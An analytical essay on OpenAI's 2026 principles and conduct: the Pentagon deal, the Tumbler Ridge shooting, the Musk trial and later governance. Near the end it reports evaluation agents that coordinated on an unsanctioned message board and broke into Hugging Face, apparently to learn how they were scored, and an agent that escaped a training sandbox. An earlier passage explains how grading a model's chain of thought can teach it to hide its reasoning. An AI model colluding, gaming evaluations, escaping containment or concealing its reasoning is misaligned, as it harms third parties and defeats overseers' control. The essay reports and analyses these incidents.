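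OpenAI relies at least as much on technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety software, and staff with security clearances monitor the work. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. These protections may well be better than contractual language, but The Intercept complained that OpenAI offered no proof, and outsiders cannot easily inspect a classified system.

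The surveillance wording in the table dates from 2 March, when OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract. They also ruled out tracking Americans through data bought from commercial sellers, and excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement. OpenAI strengthened the text within days and published the change, which is how Altman says the company should behave. It also asked the government to offer other laboratories the same terms, and said it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

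The principle of democratization supports arguments both for and against the agreement. OpenAI says it believes in "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process", and an elected government arguably has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces use AI. On that view, Anthropic was the lab making a key decision by itself. The opposing argument is that a government department is only one part of the democratic process. Congress did not vote on the terms, voters cannot read the full contract, and surveillance is one of the main ways AI could concentrate power. Altman does not mention military customers in the post, which leaves the question open.

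The agreement therefore exposes a gap in the principles rather than a breach of them. OpenAI could give up its red lines on surveillance and weapons without changing any of the five principles. It would have to explain the change only if the "operating principles" in Altman's transparency promise include the ones he announced in February.

The users whose boycott Desmarais reported had already shown their disapproval of OpenAI by switching to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They could switch because OpenAI had a strong competitor.

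### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police say that an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The victims were her mother and stepbrother, and five students and an educational assistant at a local school. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because she had described gun violence. About a dozen of them debated whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but decided that the activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat, and it contacted the police only after the shooting.

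Altman apologized in a letter to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. Harvey says the letter came one day before the principles. Reuters' *OpenAI chief apologizes for not reporting shooting suspect to police* (2026) dates it to 23 April, three days before the principles, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had responded by the 24th, calling the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Harvey's argument doesn't depend on the exact day. He contrasts Altman's commitment to work with governments against serious harm with a decision that "stayed inside the building" when it mattered.

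The formal systems that Harvey praised in his first test would not have helped. OpenAI designed the Preparedness Framework for severe harm from new AI capabilities, and SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A shooting by one disturbed user falls under a less prominent promise in Altman's post, made in the empowerment principle, to minimize "local harms" as well as catastrophic ones.

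It isn't obvious what that promise would have required in June 2025. Suppose OpenAI flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and ten belong to people who are planning an attack. If it reported them all, police would receive 999 mistaken reports for every correct one, many of them about novelists or people in distress, and users might stop confiding in ChatGPT. These numbers are invented, but any company that monitors very many conversations will face some version of this problem. But OpenAI's staff had already looked at this account and considered it dangerous enough to ban, and a ban does much more to protect OpenAI's service than to protect the people near the user.

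Altman's rule about caution doesn't resolve this, because it concerns how much freedom OpenAI gives its users. He doesn't say what the company owes to everyone else once it suspects that a user may hurt someone. OpenAI appears to have followed the criteria it had, so the case shows a serious gap in the principles.

Democratization, OpenAI's first principle, may offer a better answer. Eby said in February that Canada needed a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user, because a consistent standard was "the only way to hold these companies accountable". When to report someone's conversations to the police seems a good example of a key decision that AI laboratories should not make alone, yet a dozen OpenAI employees had to make it. Supporting a binding Canadian standard would let outsiders see OpenAI apply its principle.

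OpenAI's changes were voluntary. *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge community* reports that the company adopted more flexible criteria for referring accounts to the authorities and set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Courts may define OpenAI's obligations more precisely. The New York Times (2026) reports that victims' families filed seven lawsuits against the company in April and that survivors filed 30 more in September.

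### Judging a new promise by past conduct

A broken promise is most useful for judging whether a new one will be kept when the same people made both and have similar reasons to break them. That is true of the Superalignment promise, because Altman was chief executive in both 2023 and 2026, and OpenAI's products compete with its safety researchers for the same chips. The Pentagon agreement is weaker evidence, since nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promises it made there.

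The record also suggests that OpenAI interprets vague commitments in ways that require less of it. Its promise to the Superalignment team was loosely worded, and the company provided much less than most people would have expected from reading it. When OpenAI found the Preparedness Framework ambiguous, it adopted the less demanding interpretation. These are only two cases, but they matter because Altman wrote the principles in much looser language than either commitment.

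There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the record. Reporters investigate broken promises more often than kept ones, so OpenAI gets little credit for routine practices like publishing safety findings alongside its major models. OpenAI is also under more outside control than it was in 2023. It reached agreements with two attorneys general in October 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI could now be fined for breaking a similar promise if it made that promise in a safety framework covered by the law.

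Still, Harvey wrote that "the most useful thing about Altman's post is that it now exists", because it gives regulators and users something concrete to measure OpenAI's decisions against. OpenAI's record supports his point. The company's published figure of 20% allowed Kahn to show that it had fallen short, and its published framework gave the Midas Project a basis for its complaint.

But both of those documents contained a number or a rule. Harvey considers the principles "specific enough to evaluate", which is true of the transparency promise and perhaps the rule about caution, but of little else. He also overlooks OpenAI's Charter, which gave the public a standard eight years earlier and was more exact in places.

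Regulators would probably use documents other than the principles. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and its announcement did not mention the five principles. Harvey wondered whether OpenAI, which wrote the principles, was the institution best placed to enforce them. Users who think OpenAI has broken a principle can complain or switch to another provider, as some did over the Pentagon deal.

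## Former employees, AI safety commentators and the Musk trial, April and May 2026

A general web search finds no comment on Altman's post by a former OpenAI employee, though those who had worked under the Charter were well placed to judge what he had changed. Some of their earlier arguments are about the Charter and a piece of history that Altman retells in the post, but they are not responses to the post.

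### Comments on the post and on OpenAI in general

caput wrote directly about the post and was especially upset about the stop-and-assist clause, describing it as a promise "to lose on purpose if losing was the safer outcome". That is a fair description of its spirit, though under the clause OpenAI had to judge only whether a rival was careful and close to AGI. caput also thought the verbs had changed, from "we commit, we will, we expect" in the Charter to "we envision, we believe, we acknowledge", which are "the verbs of a press release". Altman does write "we believe" five times, but he writes "we will" six times, so the contrast is less neat than caput makes it.

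Mowshowitz's objection to giving everyone a superintelligence applies to the principles, but he made it in reply to Altman's blog, two weeks before OpenAI published them. In his mid-May newsletter, *AI #168*, he commented on OpenAI's conduct, sometimes favorably. He called the company's support for the federal Kids Online Safety Act and a state bill, SB 315, "helpful and cooperative".

He also discussed OpenAI's recent disclosure that it had accidentally graded some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Developers try to avoid this because a model that is rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its real reasons. According to Micah Carroll of OpenAI, the error affected several training runs, mostly for the quicker "Instant" models, and less than 0.6% of the reinforcement learning samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mowshowitz found the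 mistake alarming but was glad OpenAI had disclosed it. Disclosing it is roughly how a company that has promised to "learn quickly and course-correct" should behave, although OpenAI was also publishing safety findings before April.

OpenAI faced a lawsuit over advice that ChatGPT had given to the Florida State University shooter. Mowshowitz thought it unreasonable to expect a chatbot to refuse a neutral question about whether a gun has a safety catch, but he thought the shooter had almost certainly made his intent obvious. He saw arguments for and against a duty to report such users and was undecided. The principles leave the same question open, as the Tumbler Ridge case had already shown.

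A more pessimistic commentary in Verfassungsblog (2026), a site about constitutional law, questioned whether OpenAI would make the right decision about, for instance, a model that could automate many more white-collar jobs. This amounts to doubting Altman's forecast that OpenAI would sometimes wait for societal problems to be solved.

### What former employees argued in 2025

On 11 April 2025, a year before the principles, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit against the company. They had worked there at various times between 2018 and 2024, and included Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them. OpenAI was still planning to end its nonprofit's control of the company, and the former employees wanted to prevent that.

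They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that nonprofit control was critical to the mission, and had used the unusual structure to recruit people. They said Altman had told a staff meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was paramount in putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term financial gain. Without that oversight, they expected OpenAI to be tempted to cut corners on safety and to have little incentive to honor the stop-and-assist clause.

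The point about incentives is strong. Under the 2019 agreements, investors had accepted that they might lose everything if OpenAI helped a rival. The directors of an ordinary company, whose shareholders have not accepted that risk, would find it much harder to give up a race that might be worth trillions of dollars.

The brief also shows another way people relied on the Charter. No rival laboratory had a contract with OpenAI under the clause, but a researcher who turned down a job at Google because of it had given something up. That may not give the researcher a legal claim, but it makes it harder to treat the Charter as a statement of hopes that OpenAI could revise without hurting anyone.

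Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a sworn declaration. Markov, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, wrote that he lost his trust in Altman in 2024 over exit agreements that put departing employees' shares at risk. He believed Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew about the agreements. He concluded that Altman was probably also insincere about OpenAI's commitment to the Charter, which Markov had come to see as a smokescreen for attracting and keeping idealistic employees.

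Markov could speak first-hand about what Altman told the staff, but he inferred his conclusion about the Charter from Altman's character. Vox had reported that Altman's signature was on company documents containing the provision on shares. That makes Altman's denial that he knew of it harder to believe, though chief executives do sign long documents they haven't read. Markov also worked for a competitor by then. Still, The New Yorker's later report that OpenAI had secretly let Microsoft block mergers under the clause fits Markov's suspicion quite well.

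If Markov was right, Altman gave up less in April 2026 than the first reports suggested, because the clause had never restrained OpenAI much. Most of the brief supports the opposite view, and its signatories thought the Charter was worth defending in court.

Later in April 2025 the Not For Private Gain campaign published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Hedley, Hilton, Adler, Kokotajlo and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among those who signed it. They listed the protections that the public stood to lose, including the caps on profit, the nonprofit's claim to AGI and the stop-and-assist clause, and asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. This was a more promising route than Musk's lawsuit because the attorneys general already had a duty to protect the charity, while Musk had to show that OpenAI had wronged him.

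OpenAI answered the brief and the letter in much the same way. It said the nonprofit would remain, the mission would stay the same, and the business would become a public benefit corporation like Musk's company xAI and like Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. The remark about Anthropic was fair in Markov's case. But the comparison didn't answer the objection, because neither Anthropic nor xAI had started as a charity and asked donors and staff to rely on that status.

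When OpenAI dropped the plan that May, it credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general and did not mention its former employees. The former employees may have helped persuade the officials, but the dates alone don't prove that they did.

The October 2025 agreements kept the nonprofit in control on paper, which was the former employees' main request. The attorneys general also gained two meetings a year with the nonprofit's board and four with senior staff. But the caps on profit were removed, so the worry about incentives remained. OpenAI's directors could weigh shareholders' interests when deciding whether to step aside for a rival, as the twelve had feared, unless that counted as a safety decision. No agreement could settle Markov's doubt about Altman's sincerity.

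### Was the worry about GPT-2 misplaced?

In his post, Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2. "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry," he writes, but he says the worry led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. The Decoder repeated this account without questioning it. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, had disputed a similar account a year earlier.

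In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam, so at first it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

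In March 2025 OpenAI gave its view of this episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, and that in such a world it made sense to treat existing systems with far more caution than their power seemed to warrant, as it had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and considered iterative deployment the better approach for them.

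Brundage replied on X that OpenAI was rewriting its history. He said the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps, sharing what it learned at each one. He added that this approach had not depended on expecting a jump to AGI, and that security experts had thanked OpenAI for its care. He accepted that releasing everything at once would probably have been fine, but he did not think it would have been responsible, because OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which any concern would look alarmist without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

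Altman's April 2026 account of GPT-2 is closer to Brundage's than OpenAI's 2025 account was. Altman presents GPT-2 as the origin of iterative deployment, whereas the 2025 document contrasted it with that approach. His account still differs slightly from Brundage's in that he says the worry about GPT-2 led to the strategy, while Brundage says OpenAI was already following it. Brundage seems to be right, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, with research in between. That is iterative deployment by Altman's own description, even if nobody at OpenAI was calling it that yet.

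The larger disagreement is about the word "misplaced". Altman writes "in retrospect", so he is judging the worry by how things turned out, while Brundage judges it by what people knew at the time. Suppose OpenAI had thought in February 2019 that there was a one in twenty chance (an invented number) of GPT-2 flooding the internet with convincing lies. Waiting nine months could easily have been the right decision, even though it would have delayed some researchers and developers and would have turned out to be unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

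It is also debatable whether the worry was mistaken or just early. GPT-2 wrote too poorly to do much damage, but OpenAI had predicted spam among the harms, and in *AI #168* Mowshowitz wrote that AI was slowly making every communication channel more vulnerable to it. He thought the problem was mostly under control for now, so this only mildly supports OpenAI's caution in 2019.

Altman's choice of word matters because, under his second principle, OpenAI should start cautiously and loosen its restrictions as it learns more. OpenAI did almost exactly this with GPT-2, holding the model back while it was uncertain and releasing it after gathering evidence. In one sentence, Altman describes that episode as both a mistake and the start of OpenAI's most important strategy. The second description gives staff a good example to follow, but the first might reasonably make them wonder how much caution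 the principle requires.

He could have kept the lesson about deployment and dropped his judgment of the worry. A company that errs on the side of caution should take unnecessary precautions fairly often, and if it never did, that would suggest it wasn't being cautious enough.

The GPT-2 case is also a limited guide to what OpenAI does now. In 2019 each step had to be small because OpenAI could not recall the weights once they were released. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, so it can add a safeguard or withdraw a model the same day. This makes some of the old caution less necessary for ordinary misuse.

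### What Musk claimed, and what he wanted

Jury selection in Musk's lawsuit began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman's post. Ars Technica's *Musk and Altman face off in trial that will determine OpenAI's future* (2026) reported that Musk aimed to prove OpenAI had abandoned its mission to remain a nonprofit serving humanity "and not just billionaires".

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He left its board in February 2018 and sued in 2024. At trial, his lawyers pursued two main claims, breach of charitable trust (that OpenAI had misused money he gave for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (that the defendants had unfairly profited from it). Legum (2026) reports in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* that Musk's lawyer Steve Molo told jurors in his opening statement that the defendants "stole a charity". Musk testified that OpenAI had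 used his "essentially free funding" to create an $800 billion company.

Musk's claim resembles the criticism that OpenAI presents its business as its mission. But while critics of the post can ask broadly whether OpenAI still serves humanity, Musk had to prove that his donations came with conditions and that OpenAI broke them. The Charter could help him only a little, because OpenAI published it in April 2018, two months after he left. He can't have relied on it when he made his early donations, so his case depended mainly on the founding promises of 2015.

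Musk changed his demands shortly before the trial. In an April court filing, OpenAI (2026) wrote that in January he had sought a single remedy, that the nonprofit pay him personally more than $100 billion. OpenAI complained that he had now abandoned it for "extravagant new remedies" on the eve of trial. By the time the trial opened, according to Legum, Musk was demanding $134 billion and a return to a nonprofit structure. He also wanted the court to remove Altman.

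The January demand was awkward for someone defending a charity, since the charity would have had to pay him. The later demands fit his argument better. They would also have gone much further than the attorneys general did six months earlier, when they allowed the commercial conversion with conditions.

### The testimony about the mission

Musk spent three days on the witness stand. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026), he wanted to tell a simple story of betrayal, but the questioning revealed a more complicated one that cast some doubt on his version. The newsletter *Cool Things in Tech, April 30-May 6, 2026* (2026) reports that he called himself "a fool" for funding the nonprofit, and that the trial revealed his own earlier attempt to turn OpenAI into a for-profit business. That attempt weakens the suggestion that Musk had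 always considered a for-profit OpenAI a betrayal, though it doesn't show that the later conversion was proper.

One of his 2016 emails also shows that OpenAI felt competitive pressure long before it had investors. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes him writing that "they are playing the Super Bowl and we are playing the Puppy Bowl" (a television show in which puppies play on a toy football field). He wanted OpenAI to improve "dramatically".

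Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, gave the testimony most relevant to the Charter. He described the staff meeting where Musk told 50 or 60 people he was leaving. Musk cited a conflict of interest with Tesla and showed little confidence in OpenAI's path. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Achiam said Musk seemed to want "to race toward AGI". Achiam thought this "obviously unsafe and reckless" and told him so, and Musk called him a jackass.

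OpenAI published the Charter, in which it expressed its fear of a careless race, about two months after that meeting. Achiam's account is some evidence that people at OpenAI held this fear at the time, which counts a little against Markov's idea of a smokescreen. But many employees could have been sincere while their leaders were not, and Achiam was recalling, in a case against OpenAI, an argument from eight years earlier.

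Evidence from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was much worse for Altman. According to the same newsletter, she testified that he had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model. Murati now runs a competing company, as several of Altman's accusers do, but she was speaking under oath about something he had told her directly, and her claim is more specific than a general complaint about his character. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Altman faced accusations of being a prolific liar when he took the stand.

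Murati, a former employee, testified about Altman's earlier conduct. Like the 2025 brief, her testimony is not a comment on the principles, but it is relevant to them because OpenAI's promise to explain changes in its principles is worth little if Altman misleads even his senior colleagues about safety.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were unconditional, and that OpenAI had to restructure to keep up in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The second argument, that OpenAI needed investors to compete, is more candid than Altman's post. He had just attributed OpenAI's heavy spending to its belief in universal prosperity, without mentioning competition. Both explanations can be true, because a company that falls far behind Google can't give many people the best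 AI.

It is unclear whether lawyers on either side raised the principles in court. They had little need to, because the dispute was about donations and decisions made years earlier.

### The verdict

On 18 May a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the finding and dismissed the case. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

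Musk had three years to sue. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the jury found he was aware of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, five years before he sued, and its founders said he had known of their plans all along.

The Decoder reports, based on the verdict form, that jurors answered only the questions about time limits for suing and never reached the allegations themselves. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, and OpenAI can't fairly present it as a finding that it kept its promises.

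The verdict also doesn't show that Musk's accusation of theft was right. He wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that "the only question is WHEN they did it". The jury decided when his time to sue ran out, which it could do without accepting that anyone had stolen anything.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He warned that the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities", according to a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date his deadline to sue expired was a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's factual findings. Fortune noted that the verdict could also clear the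 way for OpenAI to go public.

### Did Altman time the post for the trial?

Altman published the principles on a Sunday, the day before jury selection began in the Musk trial. Readers may naturally suspect that he wanted to restate OpenAI's mission before Musk's lawyers accused him of abandoning it. Harvey's headline calls the timing "hard to ignore", but he meant the timing of three news stories from the previous month, not the trial.

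Some evidence supports the suspicion. Both sides had been preparing for the trial for months, so OpenAI knew it was coming. The post restates the mission that Musk said the company had betrayed, and it begins by warning against a few companies holding too much power. Even if no juror read it, the post could help OpenAI with others, such as employees, possible investors and the two attorneys general.

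However, April was so busy for OpenAI that almost any date would have looked suspicious. The New Yorker investigation appeared on the 6th, Altman's house was attacked on the 10th, and he wrote to Tumbler Ridge on the 23rd. The new Microsoft terms came out on the same Monday as jury selection, and they fit the post's theme of broad access at least as well as the trial does. Altman had also sketched all five principles on his blog on 10 April, so he didn't invent them that weekend, though he could still have chosen that weekend to publish them.

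The post was also of little use as a legal defence. A promise made in April 2026 can't show what Musk's donations required a decade earlier or when he learned of OpenAI's plans, and judges routinely tell jurors to avoid news about a case. Publishing it even carried some risk, and a cautious lawyer might well have asked Altman to wait a month. He was about to testify on whether OpenAI had kept to its founding purpose, and he had just stated publicly that its operating principles would change.

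The date is weak evidence that the trial influenced when the post came out, and even weaker evidence of why Altman wrote it. Internal drafts or messages about the publication date would be much stronger evidence. Even proof that he timed the post to the trial wouldn't show that he was insincere, because people who believe they are about to be unfairly accused often explain what they stand for at that moment.

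## How OpenAI used the principles and was judged by them, June to December 2026

OpenAI began using the principles in its dealings with governments on 3 June, two weeks after the verdict in the Musk trial, when it published a public policy agenda. It wrote that the five principles "shape how we build AI and how we engage in public policy", and presented its policy priorities as a translation of them. *Built for broad benefit*, published five days later, returned to the same themes without mentioning Altman's post. Critics who assessed the company that autumn based their arguments mainly on the law and on OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California.

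### What OpenAI asked governments for

OpenAI shortened the principles for the agenda, keeping only the opening sentence of each and dropping most of the sentences that could later constrain it. The agenda omits Altman's statements that AI labs alone should not make the key decisions, that OpenAI would err on the side of caution, and that it might have to solve serious problems before going further. It says OpenAI is "prepared to update our positions", but leaves out the promise to explain when, how and why. *Our approach to public policy*, an undated OpenAI web page, has an even shorter list, with "universal prosperity" reduced to "prosperity". Any summary of 1,100 words has to leave things out, and OpenAI had not withdrawn the longer text, but the cuts all weakened its stated commitments.

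In other respects the agenda is an improvement on the post, because OpenAI finally named some rules it would accept. It didn't say which policy came from which principle. Still, several of its positions speak to questions that Altman had left open:

| What Altman wrote in April | What OpenAI supported in the June agenda |
|---|---|
| Democratic processes, not just AI labs, should settle key decisions | A law requiring a federal agency to evaluate the most capable models |
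| Governments "may need to consider new economic models" | Work on portable benefits, tax changes, public wealth funds and adaptive safety nets |
| OpenAI is pushing to build data centers around the world | Rules making data centers pay the extra electricity costs they cause |
| OpenAI may need to work with international agencies before going further | Early thought about international bodies to coordinate on frontier risks |

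The federal agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. OpenAI wants Congress to require these tests, but it does not ask Congress to let CAISI stop a release. If CAISI found that a new model could help someone shut down a power grid, the finding would put a lot of pressure on OpenAI, but OpenAI would still decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the same day, sets out the federal part of this program. "Democratic" seems to mean mainly that Congress and a federal agency take part. That is a fair reading of half of Altman's first principle, but it gives little content to his "egalitarian principles".

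Newton had complained in April that OpenAI used its resources to fight regulation. In the agenda, OpenAI endorsed three state measures: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. (Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman helped fund, spent heavily that year against the RAISE Act's co-author.) OpenAI described the measures as emphasizing public reporting, whistleblower protection and penalties for developers that neglect their responsibilities. They do constrain laboratories, but mostly in how they behave and what they disclose, and much less in what they may build.

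OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks once Congress has adopted a comprehensive framework. The principle of democratization doesn't settle whether this is a good idea. Congress represents the whole country, and fifty different sets of rules would be hard to follow. But states have acted faster, and if Congress passed a weak law, preemption would stop California from setting stricter rules. Much depends on how strong a framework would have to be for OpenAI to call it "comprehensive".

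The firmest sentence in the agenda is "We commit to paying our own way on energy". Altman's April principles never used the words "we commit". If a utility had to spend $300 million on new lines and equipment for a data center, the tariffs OpenAI supports would make the data center pay rather than households. The April principles lacked this kind of promise, which costs OpenAI money and which outsiders can check at least in part. They can more easily check whether OpenAI pays such a tariff than whether its operations have raised electricity prices, which rise for many reasons.

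OpenAI's evidence on access is much weaker. It wrote that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over, "mirroring the broader global workforce". The first part would be true even if 40% of ChatGPT's users earned over $100,000, but only a few percent of workers worldwide earn that much. OpenAI would have to publish the actual shares to support the comparison.

### "Built for broad benefit"

On 1 June, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI listed the people who should shape AI's future, including workers, independent experts and the public, and added "not any one company or organization". A week later, Altman and Pachocki wrote about power at more length in *Built for broad benefit*. They extended Altman's April warning about "a small handful of companies" to governments and individuals, and rejected any future in which "a small number of institutions control most of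 the capability".

This partly answers The Decoder's complaint that Altman had never offered competing providers as the alternative to concentrated power. He and Pachocki now mentioned "open ecosystems" and wanted many companies and countries to be able to "build, benefit, and hold power". But one of OpenAI's three goals in the same document is to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. If OpenAI succeeded, it would run the most important tool that eight billion people owned, and would itself be the sort of institution Altman and Pachocki warn about. They don't discuss how the goal and the warning fit together.

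Altman's April post left it unclear what OpenAI would do if it thought a pause necessary and its rivals refused to join. The most useful addition came in June, when he and Pachocki proposed an international organization to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its aims would be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society could catch up. They gave a reason missing from the April post: commercial and national competition create incentives that are "hard to escape". A body with members from every leading country could, in principle, change those incentives for everyone at once.

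OpenAI's first goal, to build an automated AI researcher, works in the opposite direction. OpenAI believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff. It also expected AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment is too hard to solve quickly without this help, and they may be right. But the same system would presumably also help make models more capable. They gave a target date for the automated researcher but none for the international body, which they thought should exist "ultimately".

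The Decoder focused on a different passage, in which OpenAI wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and called that future dangerous as well as unfulfilling. It saw a shift in position and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The passage is also an early version of a worry that OpenAI developed in November, that people might lose control of the future even if AI works as intended.

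### A report card on nonprofit control

In May, campaigners wrote to California's attorney general to complain that OpenAI's board structure lacked safeguards for independent oversight. At the first anniversary of the restructuring, they published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded OpenAI on its duties under the law and the 2025 agreement rather than on Altman's principles. Nonprofit control is still relevant to democratization, because the Foundation is the main body inside OpenAI that is supposed to put the public ahead of investors.

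They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation did so on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who had once worked on alignment at OpenAI. In July it had also added two directors from banking and finance, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both joined the company's board too.

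At the time of the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards. A year later, nine of eleven did, so the share fell from 88% to 82%. Christiano and Kolter could be outvoted by their colleagues on every question. The paper's criticism that this is a weak form of independence is correct, but California's attorney general had accepted the agreement that allowed it, so the criticism applies to him as well as to OpenAI.

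The authors' evidence about personal investments is more damaging. Drawing on documents from the Musk trial, they list three cases:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, about two months after the restructuring agreement. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras.
- OpenAI was in talks to buy power from Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman had a stake of about $1.7 billion.
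- Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is also chief executive of Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners.

Altman held more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to look at his dealings before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

The report card calls this "self-dealing", but a shared owner isn't enough to prove that. OpenAI might have chosen Cerebras because its chips were the best value, and a director with a personal stake can recuse himself from the vote. The investments do undermine Altman's claim in the principles that belief in universal prosperity drives OpenAI's purchases of compute, because at least one of the largest purchases also stood to benefit him personally. The Cerebras contract is easier to criticize under the Charter,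 which promises to minimize conflicts of interest, than under the April post.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running commands on a computer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

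The Los Angeles Times quoted OpenAI as calling the break-in a "warning shot". The phrase conveys the danger but understates what happened, because Hugging Face was actually broken into.

Altman's principle of resilience doesn't cover this sort of accident very well. Iterative deployment relies on lessons from systems in public use, but nobody outside OpenAI was using these agents. The harm came from testing, before the public had a chance to adapt, and it fell on a company that had no say in the test. Secure isolation might have prevented it, but small steps between releases would not have. In the post, Altman says nothing about isolation beyond the general statement that OpenAI needs to make safe systems.

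His fifth principle comes closer to addressing the attack by seven hundred agents on another company's computers. In it he wrote that the emergent behavior of AI would become harder to predict, and proposed to learn from systems' "interactions with the world", which would include such an attack. A company that expects surprises of this kind has a strong reason to test its agents where they can't reach anybody else.

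The report card's second verdict was that OpenAI had "removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since". The first claim rests on the changed tax return, though the shorter wording was not new. The second is partly wrong about the dates, because one of the four teams counted is Superalignment, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024, more than a year before the restructuring. Further down the same page, the report card says more accurately that OpenAI dissolved the four teams over roughly two years.

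The most recent of the four matters most here. According to the report card, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team right before the break-in. As recently as late May, the company had called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Closing the team doesn't prove neglect, since OpenAI could have moved the work to other teams and kept following the framework. But people could reasonably ask who was then responsible for checking that a cybersecurity evaluation was safe to run, and the April principles don't help answer that.

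### Departures, reforms and a lawsuit

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss as uninformed, because his job was to know the safety evidence. But it is one person's judgment, and nobody can test whether a culture is "broken".

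OpenAI's reply is easier to test, since by then it had slowed down at least once. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This escape was separate from the one in July.

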